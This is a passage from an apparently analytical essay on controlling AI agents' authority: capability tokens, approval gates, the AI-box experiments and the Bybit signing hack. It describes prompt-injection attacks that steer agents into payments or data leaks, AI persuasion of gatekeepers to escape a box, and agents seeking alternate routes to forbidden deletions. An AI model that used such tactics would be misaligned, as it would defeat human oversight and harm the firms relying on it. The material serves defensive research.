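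An instruction in the email cannot add a step, because the model that wrote the steps never received the email. It can still change a value, for example by making the model without tools report $9,000 instead of $430, so the labels and the policy are essential. CaMeL calls the labels capabilities, but unlike Dennis and Van Horn's capabilities, they travel with data and restrict where it may go.

The design makes some tasks harder to complete. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 harmless office tasks as well as attacks. With Anthropic's Sonnet-5 model, the agent completed 84 of the harmless tasks without CaMeL and 63 with it. With the smaller Haiku-4.5, the number fell only from 75 to 71. With either model, CaMeL refused about 41% of the calls that tasks were entitled to make.

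In one task, the user asks the agent to read a landlord's notice and adjust the rent payment. The notice raises the rent from 1,100 to 1,200. CaMeL refused the correct update as well as three wrong ones. It probably refused the correct one because the new amount came from the notice, which an attacker could have written. But the user had asked the agent to act on that notice, and many office tasks are like this.

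*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) raises a different difficulty. CaMeL's plans are written in a restricted form of Python, which still has features that make it hard to prove in advance where information will flow.

### AgentCap

AgentCap (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) sits between the agent and its tools and issues a token for each tool call, so the agent holds no lasting credentials for those tools.

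**Issuing.** The agent proposes a call and declares its purpose, such as paying a bill. A policy engine, which uses no language model, issues a token only if all of these conditions hold:

- The system has not suspended the agent.
- The tool is in the catalogue.
- Sensitive details, such as the recipient, do not come only from untrusted text.
- The policy allows the tool for the declared purpose.
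- The agent's trust score is high enough.
- The agent already holds valid tokens for any steps that must come first.
- The new token would not complete a forbidden combination, such as access to private data together with a way to send it out.

A gateway in front of the tool verifies the token's signature and checks that the token has not expired or been revoked, has uses left, is presented by the right agent, and matches the action and the resource. The example policy for sending money issues tokens that last 30 seconds and work once.

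The declared purpose is weak evidence because the agent's model supplies it. The check on sensitive details gives more protection. It blocks a payment if the recipient's account appears only in a supplier's email, but allows it if the account also appears in the user's instructions or in a field the firm has marked as trusted.

An agent can pass part of its authority to another agent in the same session. If a token permits action a on resource r, with b uses, expiry time e and d further delegations, then the new token must satisfy

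a′ = a, r′ = r, b′ ≤ b, e′ ≤ e, d′ < d.

So authority can shrink as it passes along a chain but never grow, and since d falls at each step, every chain ends.

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap on AgentDojo and on InjecAgent, another benchmark of prompt injections. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded and the loss in completed tasks when there was no attack.

| Benchmark and model | Attacks succeeding without AgentCap | Attacks succeeding with AgentCap | Loss in completed tasks |
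|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6% | 5.1% | 3.1 points |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2% | 0% | 7.2 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.2% | 8.6% | 11.7 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 12.0% | 0% | 5.9 points |

Some of the remaining attacks aimed only to make the agent write something, which a check on tools cannot prevent. Others used details that the policy did not protect, or came through fields that nobody had labelled as untrusted. Each check took less than a fifth of a millisecond.

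These results are close to a best case because Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao wrote each AgentDojo policy by hand from the descriptions of the benchmark's tools and tasks, before running any attacks. A firm rarely knows in advance every task its agent will be given. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao also ran each test only once, so small differences mean little.

The trust score could let an attacker who cannot steal from the firm stop it from paying its bills. An agent starts at 0.8, and each refused or abnormal call multiplies its score by 0.7. Each normal call closes 1% of the gap between the score and 1. The example policy requires a score of 0.8 to send money, so a single refusal would lower a new agent's score to 0.56 and stop it from paying anyone until it had made 79 normal calls.

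### Agenra

Widening a single-use permission can block a legitimate payment and allow a duplicate one. Suppose the firm gives the agent one permission to pay the cleaner and another to pay the florist, each usable once. Someone then widens the cleaner's permission to cover either supplier, to be more flexible. The agent pays the florist first, and the system charges this to the first permission that fits, which is now the widened one. The remaining permission covers only the florist, so the agent can't pay the cleaner but could pay the florist again.

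*Agenra* (Ammanaghatta Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) presents a policy language that can detect such problems before a change takes effect. The policy language's core is written in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The proofs establish, for example, that no permission can be used more times than allowed and that a recipient's address can come only from a lookup that the policy names. The core counts each use before the tool runs, even if the tool then fails, so an agent cannot get extra attempts by causing errors.

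Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues tested the checker on 51 policy changes. It approved all 21 that kept every existing workflow intact and none of the 30 that broke one. The researchers wrote the changes themselves, so the result does not show how often real changes would get a clear answer. A change that keeps every workflow intact can also still be unsafe. In one example, an agent may send a report once, and raising the limit to two breaks no workflow but lets the agent send a second copy.

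The proofs do not cover the Python code that translates policies and calls the tools. An agent that can run its own code in the same process as the core can bypass the barrier between them.

In trials with live agents, attacks made an unprotected Qwen model send a private report in 15 of 20 attempts and a Hermes model in 1 of 20. Agenra stopped all of these, but so did a simpler hand-written check. Qwen finished only 5 of the 20 attacked tasks and Hermes finished 10, with or without protection. The case for Agenra therefore rests on its analysis of policy changes, which the hand-written check doesn't provide.

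Neither system can fully express the cleaner's token. Agenra's permissions can fix the payee, the range of amounts and the number of uses, but they have no expiry date. AgentCap's permissions have an expiry and a number of uses, but its policy language has no field for a maximum amount.

### Measuring authority that nobody needed

A firm can adopt tokens and still make them too broad. Benchmarks often miss this, because an attack fails if the agent happens to ignore it, even when the agent had permission to carry it out. Sharma and colleagues therefore tested the permissions directly. For each of AgentDojo's tasks they generated calls that the task did not need, and asked each defence whether it would allow them. Their main score is

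leakage = Σ w(c) over unneeded calls allowed ÷ Σ w(c) over all unneeded calls,

where w(c) is 1 for a harmless read, 3 for a reversible action that affects someone else, 9 for an irreversible action that affects only the user, and 27 for an irreversible one that affects other people or money.

Besides CaMeL, they tested Progent and AC4A, in which a model writes a policy for each task, and Permission Assistant and Claude Code's Auto mode, in which a model judges each call. They compared these with two reference lists. One permits the right tools with any details, and the other, which they wrote from the benchmark's answers, permits those tools only with the right details. The results below are from tests with Sonnet-5.

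| Defence | Leakage | Needed calls allowed | Attacks with all the permission they needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right tools, any details | 35.5% | 100% | 99 of 609 |
| Claude Code's Auto mode | 30.1% | Not measured | 74 of 581 |
| AC4A | 11.1% | 71.5% | 46 of 609 |
| Progent | 10.3% | 90.2% | 34 of 609 |
| CaMeL | 9.0% | 70.0% | 16 of 609 |
| Permission Assistant | 8.1% | 96.1% | 25 of 609 |
| Right tools, right details | 0.2% | 91% | 1 of 609 |

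The four defences with leakage between 8% and 11% are too close to rank. Each leaves open more than forty times as much unneeded authority as the list of exact details. That list shows that very narrow permissions can still allow most of the work, but Sharma and colleagues could write it only because they already had the answers.

### A list of tools is not a permission

Many agent frameworks restrict only which tools an agent can see. Mellafe Zuvic calls this a capability gate, but it is not a capability in Dennis and Van Horn's sense because the permission does not name a particular object. An agent with access to a refund tool can try to refund any amount to anyone. Abdelwahab makes the mistake that Mellafe Zuvic warns against when he writes that Railway's new connection for agents has a predefined set of tools, "so it's not possible for an agent to go rogue".

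Mellafe Zuvic examined the public code of LangChain and its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the payment company Stripe's toolkit for agents. All of them limited the available tools by default, but none checked whether the values in a particular call were authorized unless developers added that check. In a demonstration with a simulated shop, LangChain's standard process replaced the account that receives the shop's money with an attacker's.

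The proposed remedy, ScopeGate, is a program that checks each call against a list of approved values and a limit on amounts, and enforces a requirement that prevents repeats. It blocked the same change, all 48 prepared attacks, and all 29 unauthorized attempts by a model that could see why its earlier attempts had failed. It allowed all ten legitimate calls, but ten is too few to show how often it would obstruct real work. An earlier version had let a malformed amount through, so even a short program like this needs careful testing.

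The objection is valid for tool lists, but it supports using tokens like the cleaner's, which fix the payee and the amount. It also matters more for low-cost models, which a firm is likely to choose for routine work such as invoices. In a related test of 27 models, Mellafe Zuvic found that the 12 low-cost models attempted the attacker's action 60% of the time on average, compared with 19% for the 15 flagship models.

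A narrow permission can also change before it reaches the bank. In *CONTINUITY*, Zheng and Yang (2026), who run a security company, describe a firm that approves a payment to a merchant's alias, which another program converts into an account number. If that program substitutes a different account, every signature can still be valid. They propose that a trusted directory sign the link between alias and account, and that the system check that link before paying. In their simulations, the complete design prevented all 2,560 attacks, while the best incomplete version let 65.6% succeed. They designed both the attacks and the defence, so the simulations test whether the design is consistent, not how often such attacks occur.

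### Tasks whose needs nobody knows in advance

Narrow tokens, like hashes supplied in advance, are hard to use for open-ended tasks because the firm has to guess what the agent will need. If the tokens allow too little, the agent keeps stopping, and if they allow too much, they provide little protection.

Better software cannot remove this problem entirely. Suppose the firm issues two permissions, each for a single payment. One covers the cleaner or the florist, and the other covers the cleaner or the plumber. When the agent pays the cleaner, the system must use up one of the two. If it uses the first, the agent can no longer pay the florist, and if it uses the second, the agent can no longer pay the plumber. Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues prove in Lean that no rule based only on past requests can always choose correctly, a result from earlier work by Barth and Mitchell. The firm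 could avoid this case by issuing a separate permission for each supplier, but only if it knew which suppliers to list.

Supporters of narrow authority reply that the firm can often decide in advance how the agent will learn a detail, even if the firm doesn't know the detail yet. An Agenra policy can permit one message to "the address that the staff directory gives for Alice". The address is blank until the lookup succeeds, no email can fill it in, and a conflicting answer from the directory cancels the permission for the rest of the task. The firm then relies on the directory, which an attacker may find harder to change than an email.

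Another option is to have a model write the permissions for each task, as Progent does, and revise them as results arrive. Sharma and colleagues found that the revisions reduced leakage from 16.0% to 10.3% with Sonnet-5, without blocking more of the needed calls. Mellafe Zuvic rejects any policy that depends on a model's output, because text that can steer the agent might also steer the model that sets its limits. A powerbox avoids that risk by having users choose what to grant, but this interrupts them.

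A coding agent may need any file in a project, so the firm can restrict where the agent works instead of restricting each action. It can give the agent a separate copy of the project and a test database, and require a new token to release anything to customers. The agent could then do almost anything inside the copy without endangering the live system. But this works only if the copy contains no other credentials, and PocketOS's agent found its token in a file unrelated to its task.

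## The case that no signer will hold against a capable agent

Hardware, people, groups and narrow permissions protect the firm only if something refuses harmful requests. Sceptics expect these protections to fail as agents become more capable, because an agent that understands its signer well enough can find a harmful request that the signer will accept. People made this argument long before AI agents existed, when they debated whether a dangerous AI would be safe if it were locked in a computer and could only talk.

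### The AI-box exchanges

In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI risk, argued with people who thought such a box would work because they could refuse to open it. Yudkowsky replied that "humans are not secure" and offered to demonstrate. He would play the AI in a private text chat, and a volunteer would play the gatekeeper, the only one who could release it. If the gatekeeper held out for at least two hours, Yudkowsky would pay a small sum.

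Nathan Russell played for $10 in March 2002 and David McFadzean for $20 that July. Both let the AI out. McFadzean took longer to persuade, and Yudkowsky (2002) put the whole conversation with him at around four hours in the email *Re: AI-Box Experiments*.

Nobody else knows what persuaded them, because the players agreed to keep the conversations secret. Yudkowsky didn't want readers to see the winning argument and decide that it would not have worked on them. His later essay *Shut up and do the impossible!* reports three more games for much larger stakes, of which he won one and lost two. He denied bribing anyone or having a clever trick. Other people have played since, and one gatekeeper described losing in *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*.

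Three wins in five games is too small a sample to establish a success rate, and Yudkowsky himself calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". But the games do count against the belief that prompted them, because they suggest that someone who can't imagine being persuaded may still be.

The first two games had no agreed rules except secrecy and the minimum time. Under the fuller rules that Yudkowsky wrote afterwards, the game is very different from a firm's approval gate. The gatekeeper has to keep talking, decides alone, and must accept whatever the AI player invents as the result of any test. A finance manager can stop reading, ask a colleague, or telephone the supplier. But the AI player is at a disadvantage compared with a real agent, because he is human, can offer nothing of real value, and cannot win by tricking the gatekeeper into typing the words of release. Yudkowsky suggested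 a version with a committee of gatekeepers but left it for others to try, so his games provide no evidence about multisig.

### Oracles and boxes

*Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) examined an "oracle AI" that only answers questions. An oracle's answer has an effect only when a person acts on it, so that person does the signer's job. If a firm asks an oracle which account to pay and always pays the account it names, the oracle controls the money without access to the bank. Armstrong and colleagues thought an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous.

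Nick Bostrom returned to the subject in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which is about AI far more capable than any human. John Danaher summarizes the relevant chapter for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. Bostrom considers physically isolating the AI and notes that it might still send radio signals by moving electrons around in its processor. A metal cage could block these signals, but designers might overlook other such channels. He also considers restricting the AI to typing "yes" or "no". This would make manipulation harder, but a clever AI might still manipulate the person reading the answers.

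Bostrom also describes a dilemma about deliberately weakening an AI. It can overcome its restrictions if there are too few, but it is just ordinary software if there are too many. A firm faces a milder version of this dilemma whenever it decides what its invoice agent may propose.

### The argument in steps

Applied to signers, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The signer must accept some of the agent's proposals, or the agent is useless.
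2. The signer understands the proposals less well than the agent does.
3. The signer judges them partly by information that the agent supplied.
4. Therefore, a skilled agent can choose proposals that the signer will accept and that still serve the agent's own ends.

The conclusion does not quite follow. The agent succeeds only if the signer would accept some harmful proposal that serves the agent's ends, and the agent can find it. The signer must accept some proposals, but these need not include a harmful one. The signer's poor understanding and second-hand information make it likely that they do, because they make it hard to exclude every harmful proposal, but they don't guarantee it. If the signer will accept only one exact payment, to the right account, there may be no harmful proposal that it would accept.

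A signer must approve some requests, and an agent that makes many requests has many chances to get a harmful one approved. If a signer wrongly approves 1% of harmful requests, independently each time, then an agent that makes 100 of them has a 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63% chance of getting at least one through. Suspending the agent after three refusals would cut this to about 3%. Sceptics would answer that a skilled agent waits until it has a request that it expects to pass.

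How much better the agent understands a request than the signer does depends on the task. A finance manager probably understands a $430 cleaning bill as well as any agent does. But someone reviewing a 3,000-line code change may not understand it nearly as well as the agent that wrote it, and the change could fix the reported fault while adding a weakness that the reviewer doesn't recognize. As agents improve, they will understand more tasks better than the signer does.

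A firm can reduce its reliance on the agent's information, but it will find that reliance hard to eliminate. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* discusses outages at Amazon in 2026 that cost the company orders and revenue. Amazon says that only one of the incidents directly involved AI tools, and that it happened because an engineer followed bad advice that an agent had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. The agent wasn't trying to mislead anyone, but an agent that was would have had the same opportunity.

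The last step depends on how skilled the agent is, and sceptics think designers fool themselves about this. *AI safety mindset*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, gives the example of a programmer who invents a fast method of encryption that an expert could easily break. The programmer pictures an attacker who sees random-looking data and gives up, but a real attacker would keep looking for a way in. Sambrook and Sovio's judge model stopped crude attacks but not those they adapted to it. Their hash comparison was not open to that kind of attack, so the sceptics' case is much stronger against signers that use judgement than against signers that compare a request with a fixed value.

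### Approval for thousands of agents

Many security specialists doubt human approval because agents may send more requests than people can review, even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone. TechTarget's *AI agent security must move beyond human-in-the-loop, experts say* (2026) predicts that companies will soon deploy agents by the thousands. A contributor to the technology site HackerNoon cites a calculation for 50 agents that each use a tool 20 times an hour. If 10% of those actions need approval, people receive 100 requests an hour, enough to occupy more than three full-time reviewers.

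That allows about two minutes per request. At the same rates, 5,000 agents would need over 330 reviewers. If a firm hired only ten, each would end up clicking "approve" every few seconds.

Eric Brandwine, a vice president at Amazon Security, compares these reviewers to emergency room nurses, who respond to every alarm on their first day and to fewer after weeks of false ones. In The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing*, he predicts that people who repeatedly approve agents' actions will do a good job at first, then an okay one, "and pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job". Tony Garcia, security chief at the financial technology company Infineo, sees the same thing on his own team, where agents can produce dozens of code changes a day. In TechTarget's *The human in the loop is falling asleep*, he says overload is a greater danger to reviewers than manipulation.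 When perhaps 99% of what reviewers see is fine, they get used to approving and approve the one request they should question.

SiliconANGLE (2026) adds that reviewers may assume the agents are responsible for approvals, and that some reviewers have no real power to stop anything. IBM has gone further and called human-in-the-loop approval "liability laundering", which would mean that the main effect of a signature is to determine who gets blamed.

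These specialists don't conclude that firms should abandon signers. Amazon sets fixed rules against destructive actions, caps each agent's permissions, and narrows them for each task, though The Next Web notes that none of this is foolproof. Garcia has agents sort the requests and reserves people for irreversible actions. The analyst Jon Oltsik told SiliconANGLE at the Black Hat security conference in August that firms must choose more carefully where to involve people, but still need them to make decisions. Speakers covered in IANS's *Black Hat* (2026) also wanted human oversight for high-risk actions.

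If only one action in 10,000 needs human review, the same 5,000 agents produce ten requests an hour, and one reviewer can spend two minutes on each in 20 minutes total. The objection from scale therefore rules out sending every request to people, but it is much weaker against sending them very few, provided that the firm can tell which requests matter.

### Firms that don't wait

Even a signer that works may not last if it slows its owner down. Bostrom worried that developers would grow impatient with safeguards that kept interrupting them. *Superintelligence 13*, an online reading group's guide to his chapter, adds that controls mostly provide extra time, and that somebody less careful may build an uncontrolled AI that overtakes the controlled one. The guide also says this may be too pessimistic, since a controlled AI could be almost as useful as an uncontrolled one.

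Businesses worry that if they wait for signatures, they will lose customers to firms that don't. Brandwine says Amazon weighs the risk of untested software against "the risk of falling behind". At Black Hat, Mastercard's Alissa Abdullah described organizations racing to be first with AI while they still haven't fixed basic security problems. *Get the foundation right* (Moore, 2026) reports that AWS chief executive Matt Garman said in November that AI safety can't rely on an "emergency brake" and urged companies to be bold in deploying AI.

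Whether waiting loses money depends on the action. An invoice due in thirty days loses nothing by waiting until the afternoon, but a trading agent might lose its whole advantage in that time. A manager's time also costs money. Suppose a check takes two minutes and costs $2, one payment in a thousand is wrong, and the manager catches half of the wrong ones. The check then saves 0.05% of the payment on average, so it pays for itself on any payment above $4,000.

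The argument from competition is stronger when the damage falls on other people, because a firm has little financial reason to prevent losses it doesn't bear. It is also stronger when disasters are rare, because a firm that skips approvals may do better than its careful competitors for years before it has a disaster. By then, some competitors may have copied it or closed.

Amazon's own response to the outages is evidence on the other side. It added reviews by senior engineers for changes made with AI, Wharton reports, although Brandwine criticized this kind of human approval a few months later. Roytburg (2026), in Fortune, cites Anthropic research finding that AI could in theory handle 94% of tasks in software and mathematics but was automating only about 33%. Anthropic blamed slow deployment on legal constraints and institutional troubles, among other things, so signatures are probably not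 the main thing holding most firms back.

### What defenders reply

Even if the agent understands more than the signer, the signer can refuse any proposal they don't understand. The firm then loses useful work instead of money. However, a signer who refuses every difficult proposal gives up much of the benefit of having a capable agent, and one who wrongly believes they understand a proposal will not think to refuse it.

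Checking can also be much easier than proposing. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some work, but anyone can confirm that 83 × 97 is right. Similarly, a manager can compare an account number with a signed contract without knowing how the agent processed the invoice. So even a far more capable agent gains no advantage over the signer, as long as someone can state beforehand what a correct answer looks like. But nobody has a short test for whether a large program contains a hidden weakness, or whether a business plan is wise.

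Narrow rules remove a skilled agent's advantage in persuasion, because arguments can't change how they apply. If the rules use facts from records the agent can't edit, the signer also no longer depends on the agent for information. But the rules must still allow some requests. The agent can look for harmful ones among them, and it may be better at finding them than the people who wrote the rules.

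Delays and limits can reduce the damage when the signer fails, as it sometimes will. A $500 cap limits the loss on a payment to $500, however cleverly the agent chose it. A delay helps only if somebody notices the problem in time to act. Many organizations may not be ready even to pull the plug, an option that the reviewer Brian Clegg complained *Superintelligence* gave too little thought to. In a 2026 poll by ISACA, a professional association for technology auditors and security staff, 56% of respondents did not know how quickly they could halt an AI system after a security incident. Another 32% thought they could do it within an hour.

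Limits work well for a firm whose worst case is a run of bad payments, but they are a poor answer to the case that worried Yudkowsky and Bostrom, in which a single approval releases an AI that nobody can stop.

Sceptics and defenders also expect different answers to three questions of fact:

- Does the signer see the action that will really happen, or a description that the agent could have influenced?
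- How often can an agent persuade a signer, or wear one down, when the signer has a real reason to refuse?
- Does every route to the effect pass through the signer? Brandwine has seen agents that lacked permission to delete a database look for another way to do it.

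## Whether the signer sees the action that will execute

On 21 February 2025, several people at the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, each using a hardware wallet, approved what looked like a routine transfer between two of the exchange's own wallets. As Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025) explain in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, the transaction they actually signed, which needed at least three signatures, gave attackers control of the exchange's wallet, and the attackers emptied it. The FBI blames the North Korean government in *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025).

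### Valid signatures on the wrong transaction

The signers used a web page run by another company, Safe, to review transactions and collect signatures. Attackers had altered the page so that it worked normally for everyone except Bybit. According to Bybit, two outside forensic firms found no sign of a break-in on the exchange's own systems. Most of the safeguards did their jobs:

- The hardware wallets kept the signing keys secret.
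- The multisig rule held, because the required number of authorized people signed.
- The program that controlled the funds checked that the signatures matched the transaction, and executed exactly that transaction.

Bybit's approvals had effect binding, which DigiNotar's lacked, but they didn't have trusted rendering, which means that trusted code uses the action itself to generate the description that the signer reads. The signers read a description on a page that the attackers controlled, and their devices signed a different action. Requiring several signers didn't help because they all relied on the same page.

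The hardware wallets had their own screens, which the attackers did not control. Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, signed last and admitted that he hadn't fully checked the transaction on his device, according to Blockworks' *Profiting from disaster*. But it isn't clear that checking it fully would have prevented the theft. Rivas and colleagues reconstructed what the screens could have shown. Some wallets would have displayed only a hash. Others would have displayed named fields containing long strings of letters and digits that looked much the same in the real and false transactions. The most important difference was a field that contained a 1 instead of a 0, and Bybit had legitimately signed a transaction with a 1 there about five weeks earlier.

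Rivas and colleagues think a careful review could have prevented the theft, but Trail of Bits' *Implement EIP-7730 today* (2025) says most users would have found the change nearly impossible to spot. A rigorous check would have required comparing the data on two computers and the hardware wallet, which takes several minutes per transaction and which few people do.

Rivas and colleagues suggest that an internal service could have compared each transaction with fixed policies, and a program can tell a 1 from a 0 more reliably than a tired executive can. They also suggest replacing Safe's general-purpose wallet with one that could make only ordinary transfers. This would have made the dangerous transaction impossible and the remaining ones easy to read, because a wallet with few kinds of action needs few kinds of description.

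### Amount and payee

A 2018 European regulation, as Kodathala and colleagues summarize it, already requires banks to link the code that authorizes a remote payment to the amount and the payee. The payer must see both while approving, and the code stops working if either changes. This requirement is called dynamic linking.

A signer who sees only the amount and payee knows most of what matters about a payment, but little about an email or a deleted folder. Kodathala and colleagues tested requests that showed only these two details, using a simulated approver that sometimes overlooked a difference. On the AgentDojo benchmark, 20% of attacks succeeded, compared with 6% when the request showed the whole action.

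### From the proposed call to the stored call

Their reference design, Agent Step-Up (ASU), extends dynamic linking to every detail of any action. A gateway, which runs on a separate machine that the agent cannot reach, stands between the agent and its tools. It works like this:

1. **Standardize the action.** The agent proposes a call q, which names a tool and its inputs. The gateway turns q into a standard description, Δ. It puts email addresses in lower case and writes out file paths in full, for example, and it rejects any input that the tool's definition doesn't list.
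2. **Compute a digest.** The gateway computes h = H(Δ), where H is a hash function. Changing any detail of Δ changes h.
3. **Render the request.** If the policy requires approval, the gateway's own code draws the request from Δ and shows it on the person's phone. The request lists every recipient in its title and makes hidden characters visible. The agent's explanation appears only in a closed box marked as untrusted.
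4. **Sign.** If the person agrees, the phone signs c = H(tag, h, id, n, g). The tag names the protocol, id identifies this approval and n is a random number that the gateway uses once. If the person also chose to allow similar actions later, g is a digest of that permission's limits.
5. **Execute.** The gateway checks the signature, marks the approval as used and executes the Δ that it stored at the start. If the agent now sends different details, the gateway refuses.

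The agent may call a payment "the usual furniture order", but the manager sees which account would receive the money. The gateway displays the payment Δ, has the phone sign a digest of Δ, and then executes Δ, so the agent has no chance to swap in another payment.

The draft internet standard *Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026) requires signing software to generate the request from the exact action, "not from a separately supplied description". Schrock concedes that even a valid receipt that includes evidence of what the software displayed cannot prove that the text reached the physical screen or that the person understood it.

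Kodathala and colleagues list seven properties that an approval should have:

- **Agent independence.** The agent cannot read, forge, answer or reuse an approval, and cannot alter the request that the person sees.
- **Effect binding.** The action that executes is the one whose digest the person's device signed.
- **Single use.** An approval expires, and it causes at most one execution.
- **Trusted rendering.** Trusted code computes everything in the request from the action, apart from the box for the agent's explanation. Two different actions never produce the same request.
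- **Non-repudiation.** Anyone with the person's public key can verify what their device signed.
- **Scope integrity.** A standing permission covers only actions that match what the person approved, except for details that they deliberately left open within a limit.
- **Flood resistance.** The agent cannot win approval by sending a great many requests.

Software for building agents often falls short of this list. Kodathala and colleagues were able to test effect binding in eight approval mechanisms. Three passed, one passed in part, and in the other four the action could be changed after the person had approved it. They also concluded from reading the software's interfaces that none of the ten products they examined produces an approval record that an outsider could verify.

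### What the proof assumes

Kodathala and colleagues checked ASU with Tamarin, a program that searches for attacks on a security protocol and can prove that none exists within a given model. The model lets the agent choose every action and explanation, see everything the gateway sends back, and run any number of sessions. Tamarin proved that whatever executes is something the person approved beforehand, given three hypotheses:

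- **H1.** The person decides from the trusted part of the request and ignores the agent's explanation.
- **H2.** Only the person who holds the device can register its key.
- **H3.** The web page that asks the phone for a signature shows the same action that it asks the phone to sign.

Some of the results don't require all three hypotheses. An approval works only once even if none of them holds, and H2 alone is enough to guarantee that the person's device signed the executed action. But when Kodathala and colleagues removed any one hypothesis, Tamarin found an attack on the main guarantee.

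H3 is the hypothesis that failed at Bybit. ASU's request appears on a web page, and the phone's secure hardware signs a digest without displaying what it represents. Someone who altered the gateway's page could show the manager one payment and obtain a signature for another. The design keeps the page away from the agent but does not protect against a break-in at the company that supplies the gateway. A device that shows the request on its own trusted display would protect against such a break-in, as long as the person could read the request.

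### How much the description matters

Kodathala and colleagues tried four ways of misusing an approval after the person had given it. When the approval named no particular action, each succeeded every time. ASU stopped all four, as effect binding should.

In the more informative experiments, the agent described the action the user wanted while requesting the attacker's. The experiments covered 609 combinations of a task and an attack from AgentDojo, and a simulated approver compared what it saw with the user's task. When the approver saw only the agent's description, 54% of the attacks succeeded, compared with 3% when it saw ASU's request. The attacks in that 3% all used actions that the policy allowed without approval.

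That approver was better than any real person, because it compared the entire request with a perfect copy of the expected one. Another simulated approver believed the agent's explanation whenever one was visible. For this approver, ASU's request was no improvement, and 54% of attacks still succeeded. The figure fell to 5% when Kodathala and colleagues removed the explanation. An accurate request therefore protects a credulous approver only if the agent's explanation isn't shown with it.

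No people took part in any of these experiments, but Kodathala and colleagues tested 15 language models from nine companies as approvers. Some deployed agents already use language models this way. Each model judged 23 attacks and 11 harmless requests that looked slightly suspicious.

| What the models saw | Attacks refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's description | 30% | 0% |
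| ASU's request | 98% | 16% |

In one case, the user asked the agent to email a report to their boss, and the agent added a hidden recipient. All 15 models approved the agent's description, which left out the extra recipient, and all 15 refused the full request because it showed that recipient. The models were also less misled by the agent's explanation than the credulous simulated approver was, and removing the explanation changed almost none of their decisions.

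The 16% refusal rate for harmless requests is probably an overestimate. Kodathala and colleagues filled many messages with placeholder text to avoid using real documents. ASU's request displayed that text, but the agent's description did not. The models cited the placeholder text in 88 of their 103 refusals of harmless requests, and without those 88 the rate would have been about 2%. The placeholder text explains little of the models' success against attacks. They would still have caught 92% of attacks if every refusal that mentioned a placeholder were counted as a miss.

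The phone had no measurable benefit over a trusted screen on the agent's own computer. The two gave the same results in every AgentDojo test and in 137 of 140 other comparisons. The three exceptions arose because only the phone version had an option to allow similar actions later. But no experiment let the attacker take over the computer's screen.

### Exact but unreadable

Bybit's signers would have gained little from an exact list of fields that they couldn't interpret. A hardware wallet can display the inputs to a blockchain program, but it doesn't show what they mean. Manufacturers have tried to solve this with a separate app for each service, but Trail of Bits counted fewer than 200 apps for Ledger's devices in June 2025, and many of those were simple wallets.

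Trail of Bits recommends a standard under which a service publishes a short file specifying which fields to show and their labels and units. A wallet can then display numbers such as 500000000000000000 and 800000000 as "Swap 0.5 ETH for minimum 800 USDC". A working group of wallet developers, security firms and the Ethereum Foundation launched this standard in May 2026, with a public registry for the files (Bruikman, 2026, *Clear Signing*). According to Sourcify's *Making Clear Signing the default on Ethereum*, people still can't meaningfully read what they are about to sign, even when the code of the program they are using is open and verified.

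Trail of Bits says that under this standard no compromised supplier could tamper with a transaction without changing its description, but this is true only if the description files are accurate. Whoever writes or approves a file decides what the signer reads, and a bad file would make a trustworthy device show a clear but false description. The standard also works best once nearly every service uses it. The Bybit attackers' program would presumably have had no file in the registry, so the device would have shown raw data instead. Signers who rarely saw raw data might have stopped there, but those who saw it every day would probably have approved the transaction.

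Program code is harder still, because no short description captures a 3,000-line change. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents*, treats code changes, database commands and settings files as a special category, because they look like data but change what other software does. A separate checker for each kind of text must decide which effects are acceptable, and the system then allows only the effect it authorized. In 400 trials with coding agents, no unauthorized action got through, and the agents safely completed 231 tasks. Santos-Grueiro doesn't claim that the checkers are complete or that the code is good, so an authorized change can still be a mistake.

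### A permitted step that completes a forbidden whole

A signer can read an accurate request in full and still miss what is wrong with it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor summary totals only. Text planted in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The user permits this tool and this recipient, and the file's name is unremarkable, so nothing in the request shows that the agent put raw rows in the file several steps earlier.

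Their remedy is an approval screen that shows the consequence of an action and not only its details. It follows four principles:

- Repeat the user's original restriction word for word.
- Show the exact action, taken from a trusted record and not from the agent's account.
- State in one place what the action and the earlier steps add up to. In the example, the screen says that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor.
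- Link that statement to the events behind it, and show any gaps in the record as gaps.

The screen doesn't call the action a violation, so the person still has to decide. The information comes from a monitor that tracks where each file's contents came from. If the agent makes a file z′ from inputs z₁ to zₖ, the monitor gives it the combined ancestry of all of them:

L(z′) ⊇ L(z₁) ∪ … ∪ L(zₖ).

This is deliberately cautious, because the agent may not have copied anything from some of those inputs. For each proposed action, the monitor returns "allowed", "violation" or, if its record is incomplete, "unknown".

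Hossain and colleagues tested the screen on 80 volunteers, 20 for each of four designs. Each volunteer judged six harmful requests and six legitimate ones.

| What the reviewer saw | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The exact action, the user's restriction and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
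| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

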